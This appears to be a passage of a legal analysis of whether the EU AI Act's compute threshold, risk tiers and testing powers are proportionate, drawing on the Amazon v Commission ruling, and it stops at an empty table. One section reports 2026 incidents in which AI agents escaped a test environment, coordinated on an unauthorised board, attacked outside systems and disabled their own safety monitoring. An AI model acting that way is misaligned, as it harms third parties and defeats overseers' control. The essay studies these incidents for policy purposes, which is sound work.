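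Sunstein also makes an exception for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities and one option could end in disaster, it can be sensible to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, as long as this does not cost too much or create a catastrophic risk of its own. The €5 million duty would easily meet both conditions. A long halt to all AI development would be harder to justify, since its worst outcome might also be very bad.

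### What the incidents of 2026 add

A developer can no longer dismiss the idea of AI agents escaping their controls as conjecture, because in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

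There have been other cases. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

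A government can now prove that agents sometimes escape a test environment, work together and attack outsiders, so in Alexy's terms the evidence for that danger is certain. If a court rated such a break-in as a moderate harm, it would count for 2 × 1 = 2. The government could instead argue that the incidents make a much larger disaster plausible, which would count for 4 × ½ = 2. Either way, the court would uphold the rule if it imposed a moderate burden, but not if it imposed a serious one.

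The incidents best support duties to contain agents during testing and to report failures quickly. The Medicare case supports the reporting duty because the delay of about three months was far longer than the 15 days California allows for reporting a critical safety incident. A developer would answer that companies are already fixing the problem. OpenAI, for example, states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The government could reply that a company can drop a voluntary measure at any time.

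EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024 and must defend it with what they knew then, so these incidents cannot fill a gap in their original evidence. The incidents can support later amendments and new decisions under the Act.

The incidents also do not show that agents could permanently resist human control or cause mass deaths, which are the worst scenarios. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, which falls well short of a plan to take power. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. None of the incidents involved biological weapons, so a government that relies on the danger of AI-made pathogens would need separate evidence, such as experiments that measure how much a model helps untrained people carry out the difficult steps.

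## Would the EU's compute threshold survive a challenge?

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably survive a challenge. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to a comparable threshold, the 45 million users at which the Digital Services Act's strictest duties begin. The court accepted that those duties restrict Amazon's freedom but found every restriction justified. The compute threshold is easier to attack, because lawmakers added it after the Commission had finished its impact assessment and because compute is a poorer guide to a model's danger than a user count is to a platform's reach. A developer whose model is no longer among the most advanced would still do better to contest that model's classification than the threshold itself.

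### How the Act sorts models

Article 51 of the AI Act reserves the systemic-risk category for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. That total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

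Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it. The smaller model would still cross the threshold if its developer used more than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, about 59 percent of the compute used in the original run.

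Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training ends. With the notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The article does not suspend the developer's duties while the Commission decides, or set a deadline for the decision.

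The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It then applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

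Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block.

### Amazon and the 45 million users

The General Court (2025) decided the closest precedent, Amazon v Commission, on 19 November. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits, offer recommendations not based on profiling, publish an archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. Amazon had reported that its store exceeded the threshold, so it did not dispute the count.

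Amazon instead argued that the law behind its designation was invalid, an argument known as a plea of illegality. The Commission objected that Amazon was really attacking the duties, which had no direct legal connection with the designation. The judges let the plea proceed because the designation applied the user threshold and would be invalid if the threshold was unlawful.

The court also accepted the first step of Amazon's main argument, that the duties restrict the freedom to conduct a business because they can be expensive, disrupt a company's organisation and require difficult technical solutions. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models would almost certainly count as a restriction for the same reasons.

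Amazon then had to show that the restriction was unjustified. It argued that marketplaces could not create "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they do not form a system in which trouble spreads. The court replied that the law concerns risks to society, which arise because a large platform reaches so many people. Amazon also said that its advertisements and reviews were mostly about products. The judges responded by citing Amazon's own advertising rules, which prohibit political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content. An AI developer that has published a safety framework about bioweapons should expect a similar reply if it tells a court that its models could never contribute to a bioweapon.

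Amazon argued that lawmakers could have chosen a milder rule, such as exempting marketplaces, judging each platform by qualitative criteria, or using a presumption that a company could rebut, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for the most powerful digital companies. But the Commission's impact assessment had found that applying qualitative criteria case by case would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute the delay or the expense, and the court thought that was enough to justify a bright line.

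The court went further and held that the existence of a less restrictive measure cannot by itself prove a breach of the freedom to conduct a business. This removes most of the necessity step for ordinary economic rules.

| Charter right | Was there a restriction? | Why Amazon lost |
|---|---|---|
| Conducting a business | Yes | Consumer protection can justify even heavy costs, and Amazon gave no estimate for the changes to its IT systems |
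| Property | No | Administrative burdens do not take the platform away from its owner |
| Equal treatment | Not applicable | Large marketplaces can expose more people to illegal goods than small ones, and retailers know what they sell |
| Expression | Yes, through the rule on recommendations | Customers can still choose recommendations based on profiling |
| Private life, including confidential business information | Yes, through the advertising archive and researchers' access | The archive leaves out the most sensitive data, and researchers must keep what they receive secure |

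The General Court asked whether the duties were strictly necessary, and then openly weighed burden against benefit, only for the right to confidentiality. Amazon still lost. Advertising brought in only 7 percent of its revenue, and its economic study relied on a 1953 paper to discuss the success of advertisements. An AI developer with stronger evidence about its trade secrets might do better under this right than under the freedom to conduct a business, although it would be challenging the disclosure duties more than the compute threshold.

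### Zalando, Stripchat and the appeals

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had lost a similar case in September 2025. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through a "partner programme", and only the programme makes it a platform under the Act. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025) reports. Zalando wanted to count only the people who had seen the partners' offers, but it could not tell them apart from the rest. The judges therefore let the Commission treat everyone as exposed to the programme, according to Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*, and they also rejected Zalando's proportionality argument. A developer with poor records of its training runs could have the same difficulty disputing the Commission's compute figure.

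The pornography site Stripchat argued, among other things, that the rules on designation violated legal certainty and equal treatment, but it lost in October 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026). The user threshold now matters directly to AI companies too, since the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

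Both retailers have appealed to the Court of Justice. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*), and Amazon's appeal became public in early February 2026 (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission has also appealed, although it won, arguing that the judges should not have allowed Amazon's plea of illegality (MLex, 2026, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*). In mid-October 2026, Peers listed Zalando's appeal as pending and reported no ruling on the other two.

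These appeals can raise only points of law, so the Court of Justice will not reconsider whether marketplaces are dangerous. The Commission's appeal may matter most to AI developers. If it succeeds, a company may no longer be able to contest a law's duties by challenging the decision on its own classification under that law.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is closely related to the harm that worried its drafters, because a platform with more users can expose more people to harm. Compute is a less direct measure of danger. More compute has generally produced more capable models when developers use similar methods and data, and lawmakers could see this in 2023. In December of that year, the Commission explained that the compute threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models at the time.

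Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold.

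The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and in January 2025 R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

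Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small student model on the answers of a large teacher model, and the student acquires part of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. Under the AI Act, the student's total includes the compute used to produce those answers, but probably not the compute used to train the teacher. Models can also improve after training by reasoning at length before they answer, and the total excludes that compute.

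A model below the threshold can be more dangerous than one above it, but suitability does not require an exact match. The largest training runs are a sensible place to look for the most capable models, and the Commission can use Annex XIII to designate a model like DeepSeek's if it stays below the threshold. If the Commission never used that power, a developer above the threshold could argue that the EU does not pursue its aim consistently. The developer would struggle to win on equal treatment, however. Amazon argued that small marketplaces sell more illegal goods than large ones, and the court still found that the distinction by size was not arbitrary.

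### Would another trigger do as well?

A test of what the model can do would track the danger more closely than compute does, but the developer can only run a full test once the model exists. It knows the planned compute beforehand, while there is still time to arrange security. Tests also go out of date as models reach the top scores, and a developer that wanted to avoid the category would have a reason to let its model do badly.

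A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but a start-up can train a powerful model on investors' money before it earns anything. User numbers are a good measure of reach, which is why they work for platforms, but they become available only after release. That is too late for a model that someone steals from the developer before release or that causes damage during testing. Either figure would work better as an additional condition alongside compute, which is how California uses revenue, though an extra condition always exempts some capable models.

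The best alternative is probably to use compute to determine who has to test, and the test results to determine who bears the heavier duties. But the AI Act already comes close to this, because a developer can use test results to rebut the presumption.

Another option would be a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the world's largest training run. This would suit a law that compares each model with the most advanced ones. But companies often don't disclose how much compute they use, so a developer might not know whether the duties applied to it until a rival published a figure.

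A court that followed the Amazon judgment would ask whether lawmakers made an obvious mistake in choosing a trigger that companies can calculate in advance and the Commission can apply quickly. It would not need to decide which possible trigger is best.

### How far the right to rebut softens the burden

Amazon wanted the user threshold to create a presumption it could rebut, but the judges held that lawmakers did not have to allow rebuttal. AI developers can already rebut the presumption created by the compute threshold. This makes the compute threshold easier to defend than the user threshold, though how much easier depends on how hard the presumption is to rebut.

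The Digital Markets Act gives some idea, because its wording is similar to the AI Act's. It presumes that any company meeting certain numerical thresholds is a "gatekeeper", unless the company presents "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to the contrary. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, told the General Court (2024) that the Commission had applied the wrong standard to its arguments, and that raising doubts should be enough. The judges required a "high degree of plausibility" (Schrepel, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, 2026).

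ByteDance appealed. In October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice but does not decide the case, recommended keeping that standard. In his view, a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling", and if they are, the Commission cannot reject them without opening an investigation. He also thought a company must submit all its evidence with its notification.

Companies have sometimes argued successfully against designation. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright and rejected ByteDance's arguments outright. Every service that reached a full investigation, including Microsoft's Bing and Edge and Apple's iMessage, avoided designation.

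The AI Act may be slightly easier on developers than the Digital Markets Act, because it does not require their arguments to "manifestly call into question" the presumption. But it does not provide for an investigation, and a developer that must notify the Commission before training ends has no finished model to test, so it would have to argue from smaller versions or forecasts. If the Commission refused to look at later results, the right to rebut would do little to reduce the burden, and a court would have good reason to fault the refusal.

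The burden is tolerable for most developers. Training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, so companies that did it could usually afford to document and test their models. The burden is harder to justify for a university or small firm that exceeds the threshold using donated computing time.

### The rule without an impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI. The Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes, so the original impact assessment could not cover it. A developer would compare the chapter with the eight-week rule for lorries, which the Court of Justice annulled for lack of evidence.

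Lawmakers had some evidence about compute. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, researchers had published a good deal on how performance rises with compute, and in October 2023 the US president had ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The AI Act's preamble calls compute one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities and says that the threshold should change over time. This helps explain why lawmakers chose compute and set the threshold near the amount used to train the largest models of the day.

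It does not show what the duties would cost or how many developers would soon be subject to them. The 2021 assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, but that was for a system worth about €170,000. A developer could also argue that evidence of what large models can do, like the market analysis in the lorry case, describes the problem and not the effects of the remedy.

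The EU would rely on the Amazon judgment, in which the General Court held that a law would not be disproportionate merely because its impact assessment underestimated the costs. But the Digital Services Act did have an impact assessment. It compared the user threshold with qualitative criteria, and the judges used that comparison to reject Amazon's proposal. Lawmakers would have to show from other documents that they made a similar comparison for compute.

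This is the strongest argument against the threshold, but it would probably fail. The threshold by itself only sorts models and triggers a notification, and the facts about GPT-4 and its rivals are directly relevant to where to set it. The missing cost figures are a bigger problem for the duties that follow classification.

### Can a valid number grow too old?

In 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to relieve their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers'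 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models would exceed the threshold in the coming months. No change appears to have followed.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) puts the number of models above the EU's compute threshold at more than 30, while its *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed* gives 12, though both cite Epoch AI. The lower figure may be a count of developers mistaken for a count of models, because in June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 models from 12 developers. If so, the total is now probably well above 30. The Act presumes that all of these models are among the most advanced in the world, which cannot be true of so many.

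EU judges normally assess a law on the facts that existed when lawmakers adopted it, so a threshold that was valid in 2024 does not become invalid just because technology advances. But in Agrarproduktion Staebelow (2006), a case about slaughtering cattle to control mad cow disease, the Court of Justice held that the EU institutions must adapt a law when new information changes their view of a risk or shows that a milder measure would contain it. Article 51 gives the Commission a similar duty, which a developer could accuse it of neglecting.

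It would be hard to say whether the 10^25 threshold should be raised or lowered. The growing number of models above it suggests raising it to pick out only the most advanced ones, but developers can now reach 2024 capabilities with far less compute, which suggests lowering it. Judges who look only for manifest errors are unlikely to decide that question in the Commission's place.

A developer has a better case if it challenges the Commission's rejection of its rebuttal, because a court would assess that decision on the facts at the time. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model had appeared in late 2026, when the leading models were trained with, say, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have used 7 percent of their compute, and if it also did much worse on tests, it would not match "the most advanced models" as the Act requires. The Commission might answer that a model able to help an attacker in 2024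 can still do so two years later. That is a fair point about safety, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that compares each model with the best of its time.

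## Are the EU's risk tiers proportionate to the risks?

The AI Act's tiers match the risks only roughly, but the Court of Justice would probably accept them. Lawmakers sorted AI systems mainly by listing uses, with little data on how often each use does harm. In July 2026 they conceded that one definition could cover harmless systems and that a dangerous kind of app needed a ban, and they amended the Act to fix both problems. A company would have a better chance of successfully challenging a particular duty that costs a lot and adds little safety, such as documenting the same risk under two laws.

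### How the Act classifies a system

These tiers apply to AI systems used for particular purposes, while general-purpose models with systemic risk form a separate category. The Act bans a short list of practices, including subliminal manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it is such a product itself. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs, and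 make human oversight possible. The provider must also show that the system meets these requirements before selling it, though for most Annex III uses the provider does this assessment itself.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things like their performance at work. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

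Suppose a company sells several tools to employers who are hiring.

| What the tool does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Prohibited | The Act bans emotion recognition at work, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment |
| Ranks CVs by how well each applicant is likely to perform | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment, and the ranking profiles applicants |
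| Converts CVs into a standard layout | Exempt under Article 6(3) | This is a narrow procedural task |
| Answers applicants' questions about the firm in a chat window | Transparency duty | Applicants must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Finds a free room for each interview | No specific duties | It fits none of the other categories |

The high-risk requirements for the CV-ranking tool take effect on 2 December 2027. If the company launches the tool before then, it must comply only once it significantly changes the design (or from August 2030, if the tool is meant for public authorities). A rival that launches an identical tool in 2028 must comply from the start, although applicants face the same risk from both. Courts usually tolerate such transitional rules, but here a company's obligations can depend as much on the launch date as on the risk.

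### Lists or measured risk?

Legal scholars including Martin Ebers object that the Act classifies systems by category rather than by their actual risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, yet lawmakers did not explain how they had assessed either for each use in Annex III. The Commission acknowledged in its 2021 impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation. Parliament and the Council later added uses with little justification. The critics also object that the classification ignores benefits, so a system's potential to save many lives does not affect its tier.

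A company could use this criticism in court, since the rule on returning lorries was struck down for a similar lack of evidence. The argument would work best against a use that Parliament or the Council added late. It would be weak against recruitment, which was in the Commission's original proposal. By the time of that proposal, Amazon had abandoned an experimental CV tool that marked down women's applications.

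In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) criticises the duties the Act imposes on high-risk systems more than its list of those systems. All high-risk systems face the same package of requirements, although they pose different dangers. Park would require safety from autonomous machines, and fairness and explainability from systems that allocate jobs or loans. The Act leaves some room for such differences. Human oversight, for example, must be commensurate with the risks and the context of use, so a CV tool does not need the emergency stop button that a surgical robot might.

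The main defence of the lists is legal certainty. A company can read Annex III before it writes any code, whereas a test of actual risk would require data that may not exist until people use the system. The General Court accepted a similar argument for the user threshold in the Amazon case.

In practice, the lists have given less certainty than this defence assumes. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act. An association of small digital firms praised the Act's clear definitions, but a regulatory consultant still asked, "Are we prohibited, high risk or are we low risk?" Civil society groups feared that companies would use vague wording to escape the high-risk category. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification only around the time of the July 2026 amendments, according to *Next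 Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### A definition that was too broad and a ban that came late

The original definition of a "safety component" shows how the tiers could include too much. For example, an AI system might predict when people will want a lift and send the cars to the busiest floors. If it fails, people wait longer, but nobody gets hurt. Under that definition, its maker still could not be sure that it was outside the high-risk category.

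In the July amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council concede that the old definition risked extending the category beyond what a risk-based approach justifies. The new text excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The category now clearly excludes the lift scheduler but still covers a system that controls the lift's brakes.

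"Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images, show the opposite problem. The original Act did not ban them by name. Its main relevant rule required deepfakes to be labelled, which does little for the victim because a label does not undo the humiliation. Parliament and the Council now describe these apps as a severe risk, and the ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026.

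The ban seems to have been drafted with a proportionality challenge in mind. It covers systems built to make such images and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce them. It does not cover images made with the person's explicit consent, cartoonish images or images of people who cannot be identified. A provider that has taken reasonable and adequate precautions does not break the ban merely because a determined user gets around them. The preamble's statement that the ban is proportionate does not bind a court, but these limits make it hard to suggest a milder rule that would protect victims equally well.

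Neither example would help a company much if it wanted to overturn the tiers. The maker of the lift scheduler already has what it needed. The seller of a CV tool could have complained that the Act treated its product more strictly than a nudification app, but the sensible remedy was to restrict the app. EU courts also let lawmakers deal with a problem in stages, so an omission rarely makes the rest of a law unsuitable.

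### What compliance costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the technical requirements for an average high-risk system would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000. It expected the provider to spend another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance, and the user to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The provider's total of €9,000 to €14,500 is between 5 and 9 percent of the €170,000 that the Commission assumed a system was worth.

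The Act requires providers to run a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. This is the most expensive item for a new company. A study written for the Commission estimated that building a system from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. At the higher figure, a company with 20 high-risk products would pay €16,500 per product to build the system, while a start-up with one product would pay almost twice what the product is worth.

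The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated in 2021 that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 and that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that a firm would pay that much only if it had no quality management at all. Both sides were estimating the effects of a draft, and the duties have not started, so there are no actual costs to compare with either estimate.

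The study by Hacker and colleagues describes how companies experience the burden but does not estimate its cost. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from banking, health care, manufacturing, technology and other fields, and included civil society groups as well as companies. A sample like this can reveal problems but not how common they are. The companies mostly described what they expected to happen. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study.

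Most of those interviewed supported the Act's aims and the idea of matching duties to risk. In an October 2025 white paper, an earlier version of the study, Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act is "not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most with overlapping EU laws. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with existing German rules on risk management in banks. A medical software company said that human oversight was the only really new requirement for it. The forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich complained about having to write 20 or 50 documents and keep them up to date. Others said that small firms suffered most and that some companies were avoiding high-risk products.

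The overlap gives a company its best argument that the rules fail the necessity test. If a bank has already documented a risk for one regulator, letting it submit the same document to another would protect the public equally well at lower cost. But the bank also has a smaller burden to complain of, because it has already done most of the work and the Act lets it rely on financial rules for much of its quality management. A court would want to know which paperwork the bank still has to repeat and what that costs.

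### The duty to reduce risk "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable and conflicted with the Act's promise of a proportionate burden. A developer can always run one more test or add one more safeguard, and the draft set no point at which the developer could stop.

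Suppose a CV tool wrongly rejects 2,000 of the 100,000 people it assesses each year. For €50,000 the developer could halve that number, or €50 for each error avoided in the first year. For another €5 million it could avoid 100 more errors, at €50,000 each. Read literally, the draft required both improvements. A reasonableness test based on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution and its effect on the product's usefulness would probably require only the first.

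The literal reading was a real possibility because of what had happened with medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that allowed manufacturers to consider cost when reducing risk. The European version then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices said they no longer knew where risk reduction should end, and one article advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. The current medical device law at least provides that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between risk and benefit, so manufacturers don't have to make an electrosurgical tool too weak to work. The AI draft copied the phrase but left out this qualification.

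During the negotiations, the Council proposed covering only risks that developers could reasonably mitigate. Parliament wanted risks reduced "as far as technically feasible" and a remaining risk that was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It requires providers to reduce these risks "in as far as technically feasible". It also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but omits Parliament's word "reasonably".

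This is an improvement, but a regulator could still demand the €5 million safeguard, because it is technically feasible and Article 9 does not explicitly let a provider refuse it over its price. A court would probably not strike the article down for this, because it could read "reasonably" and "appropriate" elsewhere in the article as allowing for cost. A company fined for refusing the safeguard would have a good case against the fine.

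There is also a case for a strict standard, because companies profit when they judge an expensive precaution to be unreasonable, and the rejected applicants have no say. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge this objection and therefore want detailed guidance from regulators and a role for the people affected. They also point out that weighing risk against benefit can lead to a stricter result, since a developer should not release a system that remains too dangerous after every feasible improvement.

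### Does the Digital Omnibus help a challenger?

Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)). The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. Somewhat larger firms, which EU law calls small mid-caps, may use a short documentation form. Their fines are now capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, so one with a turnover of €100 million risks €3 million for most breaches instead of €15 million.

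A challenger would call this an admission that the original was excessive, but the preamble suggests otherwise for the postponement. Parliament and the Council acknowledge a compliance burden "heavier than expected" but attribute it to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. They say that keeping the original date was not justified given the extra cost, and they leave the main duties in place.

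Elsewhere in the preamble, lawmakers go further and acknowledge that a duty on all companies to ensure that their staff understood AI did not suit every kind of company. Companies now only have to take measures to support such learning. Lawmakers also call for "more proportionate" registration of systems exempt under Article 6(3). But they have already softened both rules, which leaves a challenger little to attack. A later, milder rule also does not prove that the earlier one was manifestly inappropriate when lawmakers adopted it. Treating every improvement as an admission of error would give lawmakers a reason not to improve their rules.

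The Omnibus also addresses the overlap that companies complained about. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws that protect people equally well can apply instead of the AI Act's requirements. Machinery moves almost entirely to its own safety law. These changes weaken manufacturers' necessity argument but not N26's, because the Commission's new power does not cover Annex III uses such as credit scoring.

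A challenge could become stronger if the standards are late again. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will now begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. A company that had to comply without them could quote the lawmakers' statement that missing standards had made the original date unjustifiable. The EU would reply that companies had 16 extra months to prepare, but a small firm could say that it had spent those months waiting for the standards.

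## How much testing may a regulator demand of a model's developer?

The European Commission may demand a test of an AI model if it would reveal something useful about a serious risk and a less burdensome test would not reveal as much. EU judges would leave most of the technical judgment to the Commission, but they would check whether it had studied the developer's case and explained its choice. A demand is therefore more likely to fail because the Commission prepared it badly than because the test cost too much. The first dispute may come from the Commission's reported plan to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents attacked other organisations during tests. The companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover tests before release.

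### What developers already have to do

Article 55 of the AI Act imposes four duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must test the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

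The article does not state how much testing is enough, so a developer could claim to have complied after an afternoon of adversarial testing or after a year of it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills part of this gap. Until a European standard exists, developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. This choice helps the Commission in court, because a company that finds the Code's tests excessive can propose milder ones.

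### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows the Commission to request the developer's documentation and any other information necessary to check compliance.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and access to the computers that host it. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. But the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and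 its decision must specify what the developer has to provide and by when.

Article 93 lets the Commission request changes from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". These can include compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but the article does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it from the market, although these measures are far more severe. A developer could argue that withdrawal requires at least as much evidence as risk reduction does, and proportionality supports that reading.

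In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a model temporarily before opening formal proceedings if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. This power appears in the implementing regulation, not in Article 93, so a developer could also argue that the Commission exceeded the powers lawmakers delegated to it.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Article 101 requires the Commission to set a proportionate amount and to take into account any commitments the company has made under the Code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

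### Finding the least burdensome test

None of these articles explains when a test becomes excessive. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide. Nine of its 22 authors list the AI Office as an affiliation, and the proposal came out of workshops the office held. But they wrote in a personal capacity, so the proposal does not bind the Commission.

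They argue that a suitable test must provide a minimum of information about the risk. They judge this by four criteria. The test should be realistic, so a test of hacking ability should give the model only the incomplete information a real attacker would have. It should be sensitive enough to detect differences between models, which it cannot do if every model passes or every model fails. It should also be specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. How far a test must meet each criterion depends on the case.

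A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with a smaller burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model or an interruption to the service.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method forms a curve, and each point on the curve is a particular test, since running the method with more tasks or better tools usually increases both the burden and the information gained. A minimum level of effectiveness rules out the least informative tests. Among the rest, a test is necessary if no other test provides the same information with less burden. The necessary tests form the outer edge of the curves, called the Pareto frontier, and balancing means choosing one of them.

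A made-up example with five tests of hacking ability shows how the steps work. The minimum information score is 25.

| Test | Cost | Information score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
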